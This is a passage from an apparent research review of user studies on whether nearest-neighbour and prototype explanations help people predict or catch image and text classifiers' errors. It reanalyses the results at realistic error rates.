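
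The separate conditions suggest that even this effect came from the heat maps. Across the whole experiment, heat maps raised the odds of correctly predicting an error by about 50% and lowered the odds of correctly predicting a right answer by about 40%. In the picture of the barn, the heat map highlighted the weathervane more than the building, which could make a participant doubt the model's answer. Examples had no significant effect on either kind of prediction when the researchers compared all the conditions with examples to all those without.

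Example sets chosen to be helpful roughly doubled the odds of correctly predicting the robot's right answers, compared with random sets, but made no clear difference to predictions of its errors. Examples as a whole were no better than none, so some of this advantage probably reflects harm done by the misleading sets. The benefit on right answers was greatest for categories that people didn't know well. For example, two pictures of each kind of terrier can teach someone to tell them apart, which is enough to predict the robot's answers when it can also tell them apart.

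### Examples in view and examples from memory

In these three experiments, people could see the examples while they made their predictions, whereas in forecasting they have to rely on what they remember from earlier cases. Hase and Bansal tested both situations with 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some worked with a model that judged whether a sentence from a film review was positive, some with a model that predicted from personal details whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and some with both.

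Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation. For the one based on examples, they built a model that gives each input the class of its nearest prototype. The explanation showed the prototype, the class score and up to six words or details that contributed most to the match.

In the first test, participants studied 16 cases with the model's answers, then predicted its answers to new inputs without being able to look back. They then studied the same 16 cases with explanations and predicted the same new inputs again, so any change should come from the explanations. With prototypes, accuracy fell by 2.6 percentage points, but the margin of error was 9.6 points, so the true effect could be a moderate gain or a larger loss.

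The second test was counterfactual simulation, in which participants predicted the model's answers to altered inputs, first without explanations of the original answers and then with them. Prototypes raised accuracy by 9.5 points, with a margin of error of 8.6. None of the other four kinds of explanation had a clear effect on this test when Hase and Bansal combined the review and income data.

One item shows how a prototype can help. The model had judged "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" to be positive. The altered version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" and changed some other words. The nearest prototype was another review that followed a complaint with "but" and faint praise. The explanation marked "but" and "funny" as the important words. Both were still in the altered version, so a reader could infer that the model's answer would stay the same, and it did. For another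 review, the explanation gave a prototype with no important words. Participants had little basis for a prediction, and the model's answer changed.

Hase and Bansal suggest that prototypes may help only when people see them side by side with the input. Some participants also said they had found it hard to remember what they had learned. But the two tests also differ in how similar the example is to the input. In the second test, the example explains the model's answer to something almost identical. In the first, where prototypes showed no benefit, it explains a different case, and the participant has to work out whether the same reasoning applies. This makes the first test much closer to forecasting.

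The positive result could also be due to chance. Hase and Bansal made ten such comparisons, covering five kinds of explanation on two tests. If no explanation had a real effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 40% chance of at least one reaching the usual threshold for significance. Asking users which explanations they found helpful would not resolve this, because participants' ratings of an explanation did not predict whether they would get the model's answer right.

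Researchers now use similar tests on language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) follows Hase and Bansal in comparing predictions before and after people see an explanation, while *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses altered inputs. Both papers test explanations in words, and neither uses retrieved examples.

Having the examples in view does not guarantee good predictions either. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022), people predicted which of four scenes, such as a bedroom or a kitchen, a classifier would name for a photograph. One group saw ten example photographs that the classifier had assigned to each scene, and they were right 60.0% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Other groups had a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, such as a bed, a sofa or a sink, and ticked the ones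 they could see in the photograph. A formula then turned their ticks into a score for each scene. With eight concepts, the highest-scoring scene matched the classifier's answer 64.8% of the time.

The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first is the accuracy of people's own guesses and the second is the accuracy of the formula applied to their ticks. The 4.8-point gap is also smaller than its standard error of about 7 points, since scores varied widely and each of the four groups had about 31 people. People were quicker with examples, taking 11.6 seconds a photograph compared with 17.4 seconds with eight concepts. But Ramaswamy and colleagues had no group without explanations. Someone who recognised a bedroom and assumed that the classifier would too might have scored 60% without seeing any examples.

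### Error rates and feedback

The experiments also differ in how often the model was wrong and in what people knew about its record:

| Experiment | Test cases | What people knew about the model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Glasgow and colleagues | 30% errors | Feedback after each photograph |
| Yang and colleagues | 67% errors | That it sometimes made mistakes |
| Das and colleagues | 50% errors | That it was wrong half the time |
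| Hase and Bansal, new inputs | 50% errors | Its answers to 16 study cases |
| Hase and Bansal, altered inputs | Model's answer changed in half | Its answer to the original input |

Whether an explanation appears to help can depend on how often the model is wrong. In the Bayesian Teaching experiment, the full explanation raised overall agreement because two-thirds of the robot's answers were wrong, so people who expected errors were more often right. If people had behaved the same way towards a model that was wrong 30% of the time, the explanation would have lowered their accuracy from 69.4% to 68.4%. With 10% errors, their accuracy would have fallen from 80.0% to 75.4%. The explanation would have helped only if the error rate was above about 36%, which is far higher than most organisations would accept in a model they rely on.

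An overseer might still want the explanation at an error rate of 10% if missing an error is much worse than checking a right answer. Again assuming that people behave the same way, for every 1,000 answers the explanation would help them foresee about 11 more of the 100 errors, but they would also wrongly doubt about 57 more of the 900 right answers.

People's predictions probably also depend on what they know about the model's record. Participants were told that the robot "sometimes makes mistakes", which would lead most people to expect an error rate much lower than the actual 67%, and they got no feedback that would have corrected them. Some of what looks like belief projection may therefore be reasonable trust in the instructions. But when Das and colleagues warned participants that the model was wrong half the time, the participants still predicted its right answers better than its errors.

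Feedback alone does not seem to be enough, at least over a short session. The control group in the baseball study saw the actual classification after each of the 60 photographs, but its score rose by only 0.8 from the first block to the last, and fell between the last two blocks. The group with neighbours improved by 2.0. The neighbours may have helped people make sense of the feedback, or they may just have been useful clues to each answer. To tell which, an experimenter would have to give some people neighbours without feedback.

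### Unfamiliar photographs and roads

Most of these experiments show little about out-of-distribution inputs. The baseball photographs and their neighbours came from one collection of sports pictures. Das and colleagues took their test sentences from the same set of news articles as the training sentences, and used only four types of propaganda, which account for most of the propaganda in that set. The Bayesian Teaching experiment was even further from an out-of-distribution test, because the researchers chose its photographs from the robot's training images.

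The altered film reviews come closer to testing people on text unfamiliar to the model. Hase and Bansal note that these reviews often used words in ways no real reviewer would, so people sometimes had to predict how the model would handle text unlike anything in its training data. However, the gain of 9.5 points combines the reviews with the income data, and it doesn't show whether prototypes helped with the strangest sentences. Odd wording is also a narrow kind of unfamiliarity, and a film review written in dialect or a restaurant review might cause quite different mistakes.

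*Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (2021) applied Bayesian Teaching to unaltered photographs that image networks tend to get wrong. Explanations improved people's predictions of the model's mistakes. Heat maps helped people predict mistakes more on these photographs than on ordinary ones, presumably because the network was using odd features. That advantage may not be robust. In a pilot for their later study of heat maps, Yang and colleagues found no clear difference between mistakes on the two kinds of photograph, and they combined the two.

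The most direct test of people's forecasts on unfamiliar inputs uses a simulated racing car driven by a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that has learned by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes* (Kenny, Tucker and Shah, 2023) introduced the Prototype-Wrapper Network, or PW-Net, which chooses actions by comparing the agent's embedding of the current scene with prototypes selected by people, such as a scene that calls for a left turn. It scores the matches with the same logarithmic formula as ProtoPNet, and the scores determine the action. In the paper's user study, people who used PW-Nets had better-calibrated trust and did better at their task than people given standard explanations or none.

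In *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) replaced the hand-picked prototypes with ones that a program selects. The program groups scenes by the agent's main action, learns a central point for each group, and shows the real scene closest to that point. They then showed 20 scenes to two groups of 25 people and asked them to rate, on a five-point scale, whether the car would drive safely. Ten scenes came from the ordinary track, where the car drove safely, and ten came from a modified track with new types of road and red obstacles, where it failed.

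On the ordinary track, people who saw the prototypes gave much the same ratings as people who did not. On the modified track, those who saw them gave lower, more accurate ratings, while the others tended to overestimate the car's safety. The prototypes therefore helped people anticipate failure on shifted inputs. But the car failed in every unfamiliar scene in the test and succeeded in every familiar one, so a person could get all 20 right just by judging whether the road looked normal. The prototypes would help with that by showing what a normal road looks like, even if people learned nothing from them about how the car makes decisions.

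Instead of the prototypes, Vamshi and Yang gave the comparison group a text saying that the car had learned from millions of simulations to finish the track as fast as possible. This gave the group a reason to be optimistic, so some of the difference between the groups may come from the text rather than the prototypes.

Kenny's later work moved to a real self-driving car, developed with the vehicle company Motional, MIT News reported in September 2026. Kenny (2024) found that explanations helped the person behind the wheel predict the car's behaviour, but those explanations described its reasoning using concepts rather than past scenes. To test whether examples also help people predict the car's behaviour, an experimenter could return to the simulated track and add unfamiliar roads that the car handles safely and ordinary roads where it crashes. People who had learned only to distrust strange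 roads would then get both kinds wrong.

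## Experiments in which people judge an answer already given

Deciding whether to accept a model's answer is simpler than forecasting it. Examples could help an overseer decide by showing that the new case is unlike them, but they could also make a wrong answer look plausible. Researchers have found both effects, though in experiments that tested whether people could detect errors rather than anticipate them.

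### Bird prototypes without names

For HIVE, Kim and colleagues ran 19 studies with 50 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers each, 950 people in all. They tested two kinds of heat map (GradCAM and BagNet) and two models that use prototypes, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. At each fork, it checks whether the photograph contains something similar enough to one prototype and follows the corresponding branch, until it reaches a species.

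In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation, but without the name of the species, and rated how confident they were that it was right. The results for bird photographs, with d′ worked out from the group averages, were:

| Explanation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 0.53 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 0.09 |
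| GradCAM heat maps | 72.4% | 67.2% | 0.15 |
| BagNet heat maps | 75.6% | 57.6% | 0.50 |

ProtoPNet did best, but people who saw its prototypes still accepted more than half of its wrong answers. Kim and colleagues interpret these figures as evidence of confirmation bias, meaning that people tend to believe an answer that comes with an explanation. The study had no group without explanations, because people with neither names nor explanations would have had no basis for judging the answers. It therefore can't show whether prototypes raised or lowered the rate of false acceptance.

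In the other main task, participants chose between four predictions. They chose correctly 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, compared with 25% for guessing. These figures cover only photographs that the model had classified correctly, so a participant could succeed by finding the species with the most convincing matches. When the model was wrong, success with the two kinds of heat map fell to 26.4% and 32.0%. The researchers did not run the task on misclassified photographs for either prototype model, and they did not ask people to pick out the prototype models' own answers from the four.

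The poor result for ProtoTree may reflect a mismatch between participants' similarity ratings and the model's scores, which had a correlation of only 0.06. Confusion about decision trees seems a less likely cause, since participants correctly answered 86.5% of questions about a simple example tree.

For ProtoPNet, the team compared rankings and found correlations of −0.25 and −0.52 in the two tasks, where a negative value apparently indicates agreement. Neither was statistically significant, but judging by the p-values, the test used only about ten data points and could easily have missed moderate agreement. The flaws that Davoodi and colleagues found in the display and the rating questions may also explain some of the mismatch.

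Participants still liked having explanations. They said they would switch to a model without explanations only if it were more accurate, by an average of 6.2 percentage points for a low-risk use and 10.9 for a high-risk one. They rated their understanding at 3.8 out of 5 after the task and 3.5 after seeing their scores.

### Digits that anyone can read

Almost everyone can recognise a handwritten 6, so if examples can make an AI's misreading of a digit look more correct, the effect can't be due to ignorance of the subject.

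In 2020, Kenny, Quinn and Keane had people judge a network's readings of digits, 80% of which were right. People rated the wrong readings as more correct when they saw similar training images beside them. *Play MNIST For Me!* (Ford, Kenny and Keane, 2020) followed this up with 349 people across two experiments. The error rates were 3%, 30% and 60% in the first experiment and 4%, 12%, 20% and 28% in the second. In half of the conditions, people saw the three nearest training images with their labels. In the others, they saw three unrelated labelled digits, so that the screens looked alike.

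Participants rated whether each reading was correct, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Wrong readings averaged 1.82 with neighbours and 1.62 without in the first experiment, and 1.40 and 1.24 in the second. Neighbours made no clear difference to ratings of right readings, which averaged about 4.7 either way in the first experiment.

Ford and colleagues suggest that the neighbours show the network working consistently from misleading data. In one case it had read a 6 as a 0, and the neighbours were 0s that looked like 6s. Someone who sees these can understand how the mistake happened, and may rate it less harshly without believing it is correct. Even with neighbours, the average rating remained near the bottom of the scale. An overseer who gave such ratings would presumably still have rejected most of the wrong readings.

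The error rate had a larger effect than the examples. In the first experiment, the average rating of wrong readings rose from 1.23 when 3% of readings were wrong to 1.93 at 30% and 1.99 at 60%. But 3% of 30 readings is a single error, so the 1.23 average depends heavily on which image people saw. People's overall trust in the system fell as errors became more common, and the examples did not raise it.

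In the later Kannada experiment, where people couldn't read the script, wrong answers shown with ordinary nearest neighbours averaged 2.83 on a similar scale, a full point higher than in either of these experiments. The networks and images also differed, but a gap that large suggests that examples are more dangerous when the viewer can't independently check the answer.

### Everyday objects and dog breeds

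In a larger study, *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) recruited 320 people without special expertise to judge a classifier's labels for familiar or unfamiliar subjects. About half judged labels for ImageNet photographs, many of which show household objects, and the rest judged the same classifier's labels for photographs of 120 dog breeds. Everyone saw the classifier's label and its confidence. Some also saw a heat map, and others saw the three nearest training photographs from the predicted class.

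A third of the photographs were ordinary images that the classifier had labelled correctly, a third were ordinary images that it had mislabelled, and a third were adversarial images, which the researchers had altered slightly to make it fail. Over all three kinds, people shown neighbours judged 76.1% of the ImageNet labels correctly, compared with 72.4% for those shown only the confidence score and between 72.1% and 73.9% for those shown heat maps. On dogs, people did worse with neighbours (57.2%) than with the confidence score alone (61.7%).

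The ordinary photographs show what the neighbours did to people's judgement:

| Subject and display | Errors caught | Right answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, confidence only | 60.8% | 14.4% | 1.34 |
| ImageNet, with neighbours | 63.3% | 10.7% | 1.58 |
| Dogs, confidence only | 41.7% | 24.9% | 0.47 |
| Dogs, with neighbours | 33.0% | 20.4% | 0.39 |

With ImageNet images, neighbours helped people catch slightly more errors and reject fewer right answers. With dog images, neighbours led people to accept more answers, both right and wrong, and made them slightly worse at telling them apart.

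The pictures suggest why. The classifier labelled one adversarial photograph of a bee-eater "lorikeet", and the neighbours were lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked. A person could see the mismatch without knowing either bird. The neighbours of a mislabelled dog, however, often belonged to a breed that looked almost identical to the right one, so they seemed to confirm the wrong label.

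Before every question, all participants, including those not shown nearest neighbours, read a short definition of the label and saw three random training photographs that the classifier had put in that class correctly and confidently. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding the nearest examples to typical ones. On dogs, that effect was mostly false reassurance. Comparing the nearest examples with no examples might have given a different result.

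The adversarial images were the closest this experiment came to inputs outside the training distribution. Participants didn't know which images were adversarial. On adversarial ImageNet photographs, people shown neighbours rejected 75.1% of the wrong labels, about four points more than people shown confidence alone. On adversarial dog images, people shown confidence alone did best. Adversarial images are unusual among unfamiliar inputs because they look normal to a person, whereas a photograph of an unknown animal, or one taken in strange light, might be hard for the person as well as the model.

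Nguyen and colleagues also tested 11 researchers in machine learning and computer vision on ImageNet. The six shown neighbours averaged 76.7%, and the five shown heat maps averaged 68.0%. These participants knew how the explanations worked but weren't chosen for knowledge of what the photographs showed. With neighbours, they averaged almost the same as ordinary participants.

### Boxes around the matching parts

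When an explanation is a row of whole photographs, people have to guess which parts the model compared. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen tried marking those parts in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022). Their baseline was a plain neighbour classifier, which compares whole-image embeddings and picks the most common class among the 20 nearest training photographs. Its explanation shows up to five of those neighbours from that class.

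The new classifiers start with the 50 nearest photographs and divide each into a grid of 49 patches. They match patches of the new photograph with patches of each stored one, keep the five most useful pairs, and re-rank the 50 photographs by the similarity of those pairs. The top 20 then determine the answer. The explanation shows up to five neighbours from the winning class, with boxes around the matching patches.

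The researchers tested this on ImageNet and on the 200 bird species, with about 60 people for each display and subject. Half of the answers were wrong. For birds, the accuracy and acceptance rates imply the following results for four of the displays, including one version of the new method with and without its boxes:

| Display | Errors caught | Right answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, no neighbours | 41% | 10% | 1.05 |
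| Plain neighbour classifier | 33% | 4% | 1.35 |
| Patch-matching classifier, boxes hidden | 39% | 7% | 1.17 |
| Patch-matching classifier, boxes shown | 53% | 14% | 1.17 |

People with plain neighbours accepted 81.5% of all the answers they saw, including 66.8% of the wrong ones. Their most common mistake was accepting a California gull labelled as a western gull, which 21 people did. The second most common was accepting an elegant tern labelled as a Caspian tern, which 13 did.

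Nguyen and colleagues conclude that plain neighbours tend to fool people, because the method picks photographs that resemble the new one whether or not the answer is right. The high acceptance rate for wrong answers supports this. But people with plain neighbours also accepted about 96% of the right answers and, measured by d′, separated right from wrong better than people with no neighbours. This comparison is rough, because each group judged a different classifier's answers and d′ is less reliable when a rate is close to 0 or 100%.

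The last two rows make a cleaner comparison because they use the same classifier and the same way of choosing neighbours. Showing the boxes raised the share of errors that people caught from 39% to 53%, but it also doubled the share of right answers they rejected, and d′ stayed at 1.17. The boxes seem to have made people more suspicious overall, but no better at telling wrong answers from right ones. This fits one of the researchers' suggestions, that some boxes fell on background or uninformative patches and lowered people's confidence in the classifier.

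On ImageNet, people did best without neighbours. They correctly judged 81.6% of the ordinary classifier's answers, compared with 75.8% of the plain neighbour classifier's and 77% to 79% of the patch-matching classifiers', with or without boxes. Neighbours had helped on ImageNet in the 2021 study, but there everyone judged the same classifier, and the researchers looked up its neighbours afterwards. In 2022, the neighbour and patch-matching classifiers used the neighbours to choose their answers. A neighbour classifier goes wrong when many photographs from the wrong class lie close to the new one, so its mistakes may be harder to spot from those photographs.

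The same team tested its classifiers on four collections of images unlike their training photographs: black-and-white sketches, adversarial photographs, artworks such as cartoons, and photographs with a small printed patch designed to make a network label them "toaster". The patch-matching classifiers beat the ordinary one on all four, by 1.3 to 4.8 percentage points, though they labelled only about a quarter of the sketches correctly.

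The user study used only ordinary test photographs, so no person judged any of those images. The gains are in the classifier's performance and don't show whether boxes help an overseer judge a sketch. An ordinary photograph of an ibex suggests how they might. The plain neighbour classifier labelled it "parachute", and its neighbours showed parachutes against a blue sky with clouds like those behind the ibex. As with the camel on sand, an example like that reveals both the error and its likely cause. The patch-matching classifier mostly matched the animal and labelled it correctly.

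### Examples against ingredient lists

The image studies mainly compare examples with heat maps, but Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, compared examples with explanations that invite reasoning from a general rule. Participants saw a plate of food and decided whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of its nutrients. A simulated AI system that was right 75% of the time recommended an answer. Its explanation was either four photographs of plates it supposedly considered similar or a list of the main ingredients it had supposedly recognised.

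The experiment had two forms. In the first, 183 people saw the true fat content and the explanation, and predicted what the system would decide. In the second, 102 different people made their own decision about the food. Of these, 65 saw recommendations with explanations, 19 saw recommendations alone and 18 had no AI help.

| Measure | Photographs | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| System's decisions predicted correctly | 64% | 64% |
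| Own decision correct when the system was right | 78% | 81% |
| Own decision correct when the system was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The two kinds of explanation appeared equally good in the prediction task, but when people had to decide for themselves, examples helped them resist considerably more of the bad advice than the other kind did. The main results held when the researchers repeated both experiments.

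Buçinca and colleagues think that effort explains the mismatch. People have to study the explanation to predict the system's answer, but they can decide about the food while barely looking at the explanation. Checking a list of ingredients takes thought, so people may have skipped it and trusted the recommendation. Photographs take less work to check. In one case, the system mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and four pictures of fries beside the plate of churros revealed the error.

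People's preferences did not predict what helped them. When they made their own decisions, 63% preferred the system that listed ingredients and 65% trusted it more, although they caught fewer of its errors. In the prediction task, most people preferred the photographs.

These results favour examples, but the researchers designed the system's errors and explanations themselves. The photographs reflected mistakes that a person could recognise, which a real network's neighbours may not do. The researchers also give no separate figure for how often people resisted bad advice without any explanation, so the experiment shows that photographs exposed errors better than lists did, but not whether they were better than no explanation.

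### When the examples include the model's mistakes

The examples so far showed a class label or the model's current answer, but not whether the model had been right about those stored cases. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) added that information in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* and recorded how people used it.

Half of the study's 26 participants judged whether a person in US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. The other half guessed someone's profession from an online biography. Each participant first judged 16 cases alone, then again with a model's answers, thinking aloud. Ten of the answers were right and six were wrong. For eight cases, an explanation showed how much each feature or word had contributed to the model's answer. For the other eight, it showed the two nearest training cases, each with the true answer and the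 model's prediction.

With examples, people were right 71% of the time on both the income and biography tasks, compared with 62.5% for the model and about 60% for people without help. With feature scores, they were right 61% of the time on incomes and 64% on biographies. The scores made people more likely to follow the model when it was wrong, while with examples their accuracy on those cases was about the same as without AI help. The gain from examples therefore came mostly from people accepting more of the model's right answers without accepting more of its wrong ones.

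The researchers identified three ways people came to override the model, based on the recordings. Some had a strong feeling about the answer and ignored the model when it disagreed. Others used what they knew about particular features to find fault with the explanation. The third way was to notice a sign that the model was unreliable on this kind of case, which examples were especially good at revealing.

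The detailed counts show how much this mattered. In the 78 judgements where the model was wrong and people had examples, they overrode it as follows:

| Model's record on the two examples | Times people overrode its wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Wrong on both | 20 of 23 |
| Right on one | 5 of 22 |
| Right on both | 9 of 33 |

When the model had been wrong on both neighbours, people nearly always rejected its answer. Otherwise, they accepted about three-quarters of its wrong answers. In this study, the model was never right when it had been wrong on both neighbours, so rejecting its answer on that basis was never a mistake. That was probably luck, given how few cases were selected, and a larger set would almost certainly include some false alarms.

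People still relied partly on similarity. They checked whether the examples resembled the case they were judging, and sometimes learned a new clue from them. One participant who had first guessed "psychologist" noticed that an organisation in the case also appeared in an example, worked out that it had to do with teaching, and switched to "teacher".

Chen and colleagues use the same idea to explain a conflicting result from an earlier study by Wang and Yin, which found no advantage for examples over feature scores. Participants in that study saw only examples that the model had classified correctly, so they could not have learned from them that the model was unreliable on similar cases.

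Chen's experiment was small, and most participants worked with machine learning or knew it well. Thinking aloud may also have changed their behaviour. When Buçinca and colleagues asked 11 people to think aloud about the plates of food, most preferred the photographs. People in the prediction task had also preferred them, but people who decided silently had not. Overseers who work quickly and silently might pay less attention to the examples than Chen's participants did.

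### Knowledge, look-alikes and error rates

Whether examples help seems to depend first on whether the viewer can tell when they don't fit. Most people can do this with household objects and plates of food, but most can't with dogs and birds, where the nearest examples tend to reassure them. These experiments can't fully separate the effect of the viewer's knowledge from the effect of how similar the classes look, because the subjects people knew least about also had the most look-alikes. Testing dog breeders on dogs would help, since breeders know the differences but face the same similar-looking breeds.

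Having heard of a class doesn't appear to be enough to judge its labels reliably. Nguyen and colleagues (2021) asked participants before each question whether they already knew the class. When shown neighbours, participants judged 76.5% of the labels correctly for ImageNet classes they knew and 74.3% for those they didn't. For dogs, the figures were 56.4% and 57.8%. Someone may know what a Gordon setter is and still be unable to distinguish it from other large black and tan dogs.

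A record of past errors may be more useful to people with little knowledge, because they can use it without judging similarity. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the scores of the five people who had done worst on their own rose from 43.8% to 52.5% with examples. Five people are too few to establish this, and some of them would have improved on a second attempt anyway.

As in the prediction experiments, the model's error rate then decides whether a change in people's behaviour looks like an improvement. If a share e of the answers is wrong, the effect of an explanation on accuracy is

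change = (1 − e) × (change on right answers) + e × (change on wrong answers).

On the ordinary dog photographs, neighbours raised people's accuracy by 4.4 points when the classifier was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. Neighbours therefore improve accuracy overall only if the classifier mislabels fewer than about 34% of these photographs. In the test it had mislabelled half of them, so neighbours lowered accuracy. In practice, the classifier mislabels only about 23% of dog photographs. When the researchers weighted the results to match the real mix of easy and hard photographs, people with neighbours scored an estimated 82.9%, which was higher than with any other display and higher than a simple cut-off on the classifier's confidence.

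The reversal is in the opposite direction for the boxes on bird photographs. They raised people's accuracy from 65.7% to 69.7% on the balanced test, but the patch-matching classifier is wrong on only about 17% of bird photographs, and at that rate the same behaviour would lower accuracy from 83.6% to 80.5%. Out of 1,000 photographs, people would catch about 24 more of the 167 errors but wrongly reject about 56 more correct answers.

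Reassurance is more dangerous on unfamiliar inputs, because AI systems usually make more errors on them. If the dog classifier moved to a setting where 60% of its labels were wrong and people behaved as before, showing them neighbours would lower their accuracy by about 3.5 points instead of raising it by about 1.4.

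## Which examples to show

In the experiments where neighbours reassured people about wrong labels for dogs and birds, the pictures all came from the class that the model had predicted. A designer can choose other pictures without changing the model's answer, and this choice affects which mistakes a viewer is able to notice. For the elegant tern that the classifier labelled "Caspian tern", the main options are:

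| Rule | Pictures | What a viewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest cases in the predicted class | The Caspian terns most like this bird | Whether any Caspian tern looks like it |
| Nearest case in each likely class | The most similar Caspian tern, elegant tern, least tern and so on | Whether another species fits better |
| Typical cases of the predicted class | Ordinary Caspian terns | Whether it looks like an ordinary Caspian tern |
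| Prototypes and criticisms | Ordinary Caspian terns and some unusual ones, such as chicks | How much the species varies |

Bayesian Teaching, which shows two pictures from each of two categories, resembles the second rule. Cases near a class boundary can serve a similar purpose.

### Evidence chosen to agree

A display of examples is evidence for an answer only if it would probably look different when the answer was wrong. When the program picks the pictures in the predicted class that are most like the new one, they all share the predicted label and can resemble the new picture even if the answer is wrong.

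A rough calculation shows how much this search matters. CUB-200 has about 30 training photographs of each species. Suppose a viewer would find 30% of the photographs of the right species a convincing match for the new bird, and 10% of those of a look-alike species. If the program shows a random photograph of the predicted species, a convincing match is three times as likely when the label is right as when it is wrong.

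Now suppose the program shows the best match of the 30. If the photographs vary independently and the network ranks them as a person would, the chance of a convincing match is 1 − 0.7³⁰, or almost 100%, when the label is right, and 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%, when it is wrong. These chances are so close that a convincing match gives the viewer almost no help in judging whether the label is right.

A poor match would be strong evidence of a mistake, because it would mean that not even the best of 30 photographs resembled the bird. This may be how people could tell that the bee-eater was not a lorikeet. But when species look alike, only 4% of wrong labels in this example would produce a poor match.

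One remedy is to search every likely class equally hard, so that the viewer compares the best Caspian tern example with the best elegant tern example. *Comparables XAI* cites earlier work on sketches in which comparative examples revealed an AI system's limitations better than typical examples of a class did.

### One neighbour from each likely species

Nguyen and colleagues tested this remedy in *PCNN* with 60 people from their own university who had no special expertise. Thirty-three saw the five nearest photographs from the predicted species. The other 27 saw the nearest photograph from each of the five species the classifier ranked most likely. Each person accepted or rejected the classifier's labels for 30 birds, drawn at random from 300 it had labelled correctly and 300 it had mislabelled. Both groups also saw the classifier's confidence in its answer, but not in the alternatives.

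| Pictures | Errors caught | Right answers rejected | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five from the predicted species | 22.3% | 9.0% | 54.6% | 0.58 |
| One from each of five species | 49.3% | 20.2% | 64.6% | 0.82 |

Part of the ten-point gain in accuracy comes from differences in the birds each group saw. The first group happened to judge 525 wrong answers and 465 right ones, while the second judged almost equal numbers. If both groups had judged equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the scores would have been 56.6% and 64.5%, a gain of about eight points.

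The people who saw five species were much readier to reject an answer, but that doesn't fully explain the result. At a d′ of 0.58, anyone who caught 49% of the errors would also have rejected about 28% of the right answers, and this group rejected only 20%. However, the evidence that they discriminated better is weaker than the evidence that they were more suspicious. Even if every judgement was independent, the 0.24 rise in d′ has a standard error of about 0.14, so it could be chance.

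People still missed half of the errors, although the right species was usually on the screen. When the bird classifier's first choice is wrong, its five most likely species include the right one about 82% of the time. Its second choice is right in about 51% of these cases, so the viewer would often see the correct answer even if only one alternative were shown.

The study used an improved version of that classifier, which makes the same kind of comparison automatically. A second network compares the new photograph with the nearest one from each of the ten most likely species and estimates the chance that the two birds belong to the same species. The program multiplies this estimate by the original confidence in that species. For the elegant tern, the estimates were 0.33 for Caspian tern and 0.99 for elegant tern. Confidence in Caspian tern therefore fell from 64% to 21%, confidence in elegant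 tern stayed at about 31%, and the label changed correctly to elegant tern.

This step raised the classifier's accuracy on birds from 85.8% to 88.6%. Accuracy rose only to 86.6% when the researchers trained the second network to tell birds apart from randomly chosen species instead of likely alternatives. People may also learn more from look-alike species than from random ones.

Nguyen and colleagues later repeated the human study with dog breeds. Accuracy rose from 63.6% with pictures of the predicted breed to 69.2% with pictures of the likely breeds, and people again caught more errors.

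### At the classifier's real error rate

Half of the answers in the bird study were wrong, but the improved classifier mislabels only 11.4% of ordinary test photographs. Nguyen and colleagues did not work out what their participants' behaviour would mean at that rate. Applying the same percentages to 1,000 photographs gives:

| Pictures | Errors caught (of 114) | Right answers rejected (of 886) | Accuracy |
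|---|---|---|---|
| Five from the predicted species | 25 | 80 | 83% |
| One from each of five species | 56 | 179 | 76% |
| None, accepting every answer | 0 | 0 | 88.6% |

As with the boxes on bird photographs, the result reverses at the real error rate. The display that was ahead by ten points in the experiment is behind by seven, even though its viewers have the higher d′.

Accuracy treats the two kinds of mistake as equally bad, which an overseer may not. Switching from one species to five catches 31 more errors at the price of 99 more false alarms, or 3.2 false alarms for each error. The switch is worth making if

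cost of a missed error / cost of a false alarm > [(1 − e)/e] × (0.112/0.270),

where e is the classifier's error rate and the last two numbers are the increases in the shares of right and wrong answers that people reject. At an error rate of 11.4% the threshold is 3.2. At 2% it would be about 20, and at 30% it would be just under 1.

Showing five photographs of the predicted species, the usual display, is better than accepting every answer only if a missed error is at least 3.1 times as bad as a false alarm. At 3.2 times, the five-species display is already better than the usual one, so the usual display is almost never the best of the three options. Above about 12 times, it would be better to send every photograph for a full check. Accepting the labels is probably good enough for a casual birdwatching app, but a survey that decides whether to protect a nesting site might well justify three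 needless checks to catch one more mistake.

These estimates assume that people behave the same when errors are rare, but they would probably become more trusting if only one answer in nine was wrong. If people who saw five species kept their d′ of 0.82 but rejected only 9% of right answers, as the other group did, they would catch about 34 of the 114 errors, compared with that group's 25, with the same 80 false alarms. They might also stop looking carefully, which would lower their d′.

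Even the ideal level of suspicion would hardly improve accuracy. With a d′ of 0.82 and an error rate of 11.4%, the most accurate policy is to reject almost nothing, which yields about one more correct decision per 2,000 photographs than accepting everything. The case for the five-species display at this error rate depends on missed errors doing serious harm.

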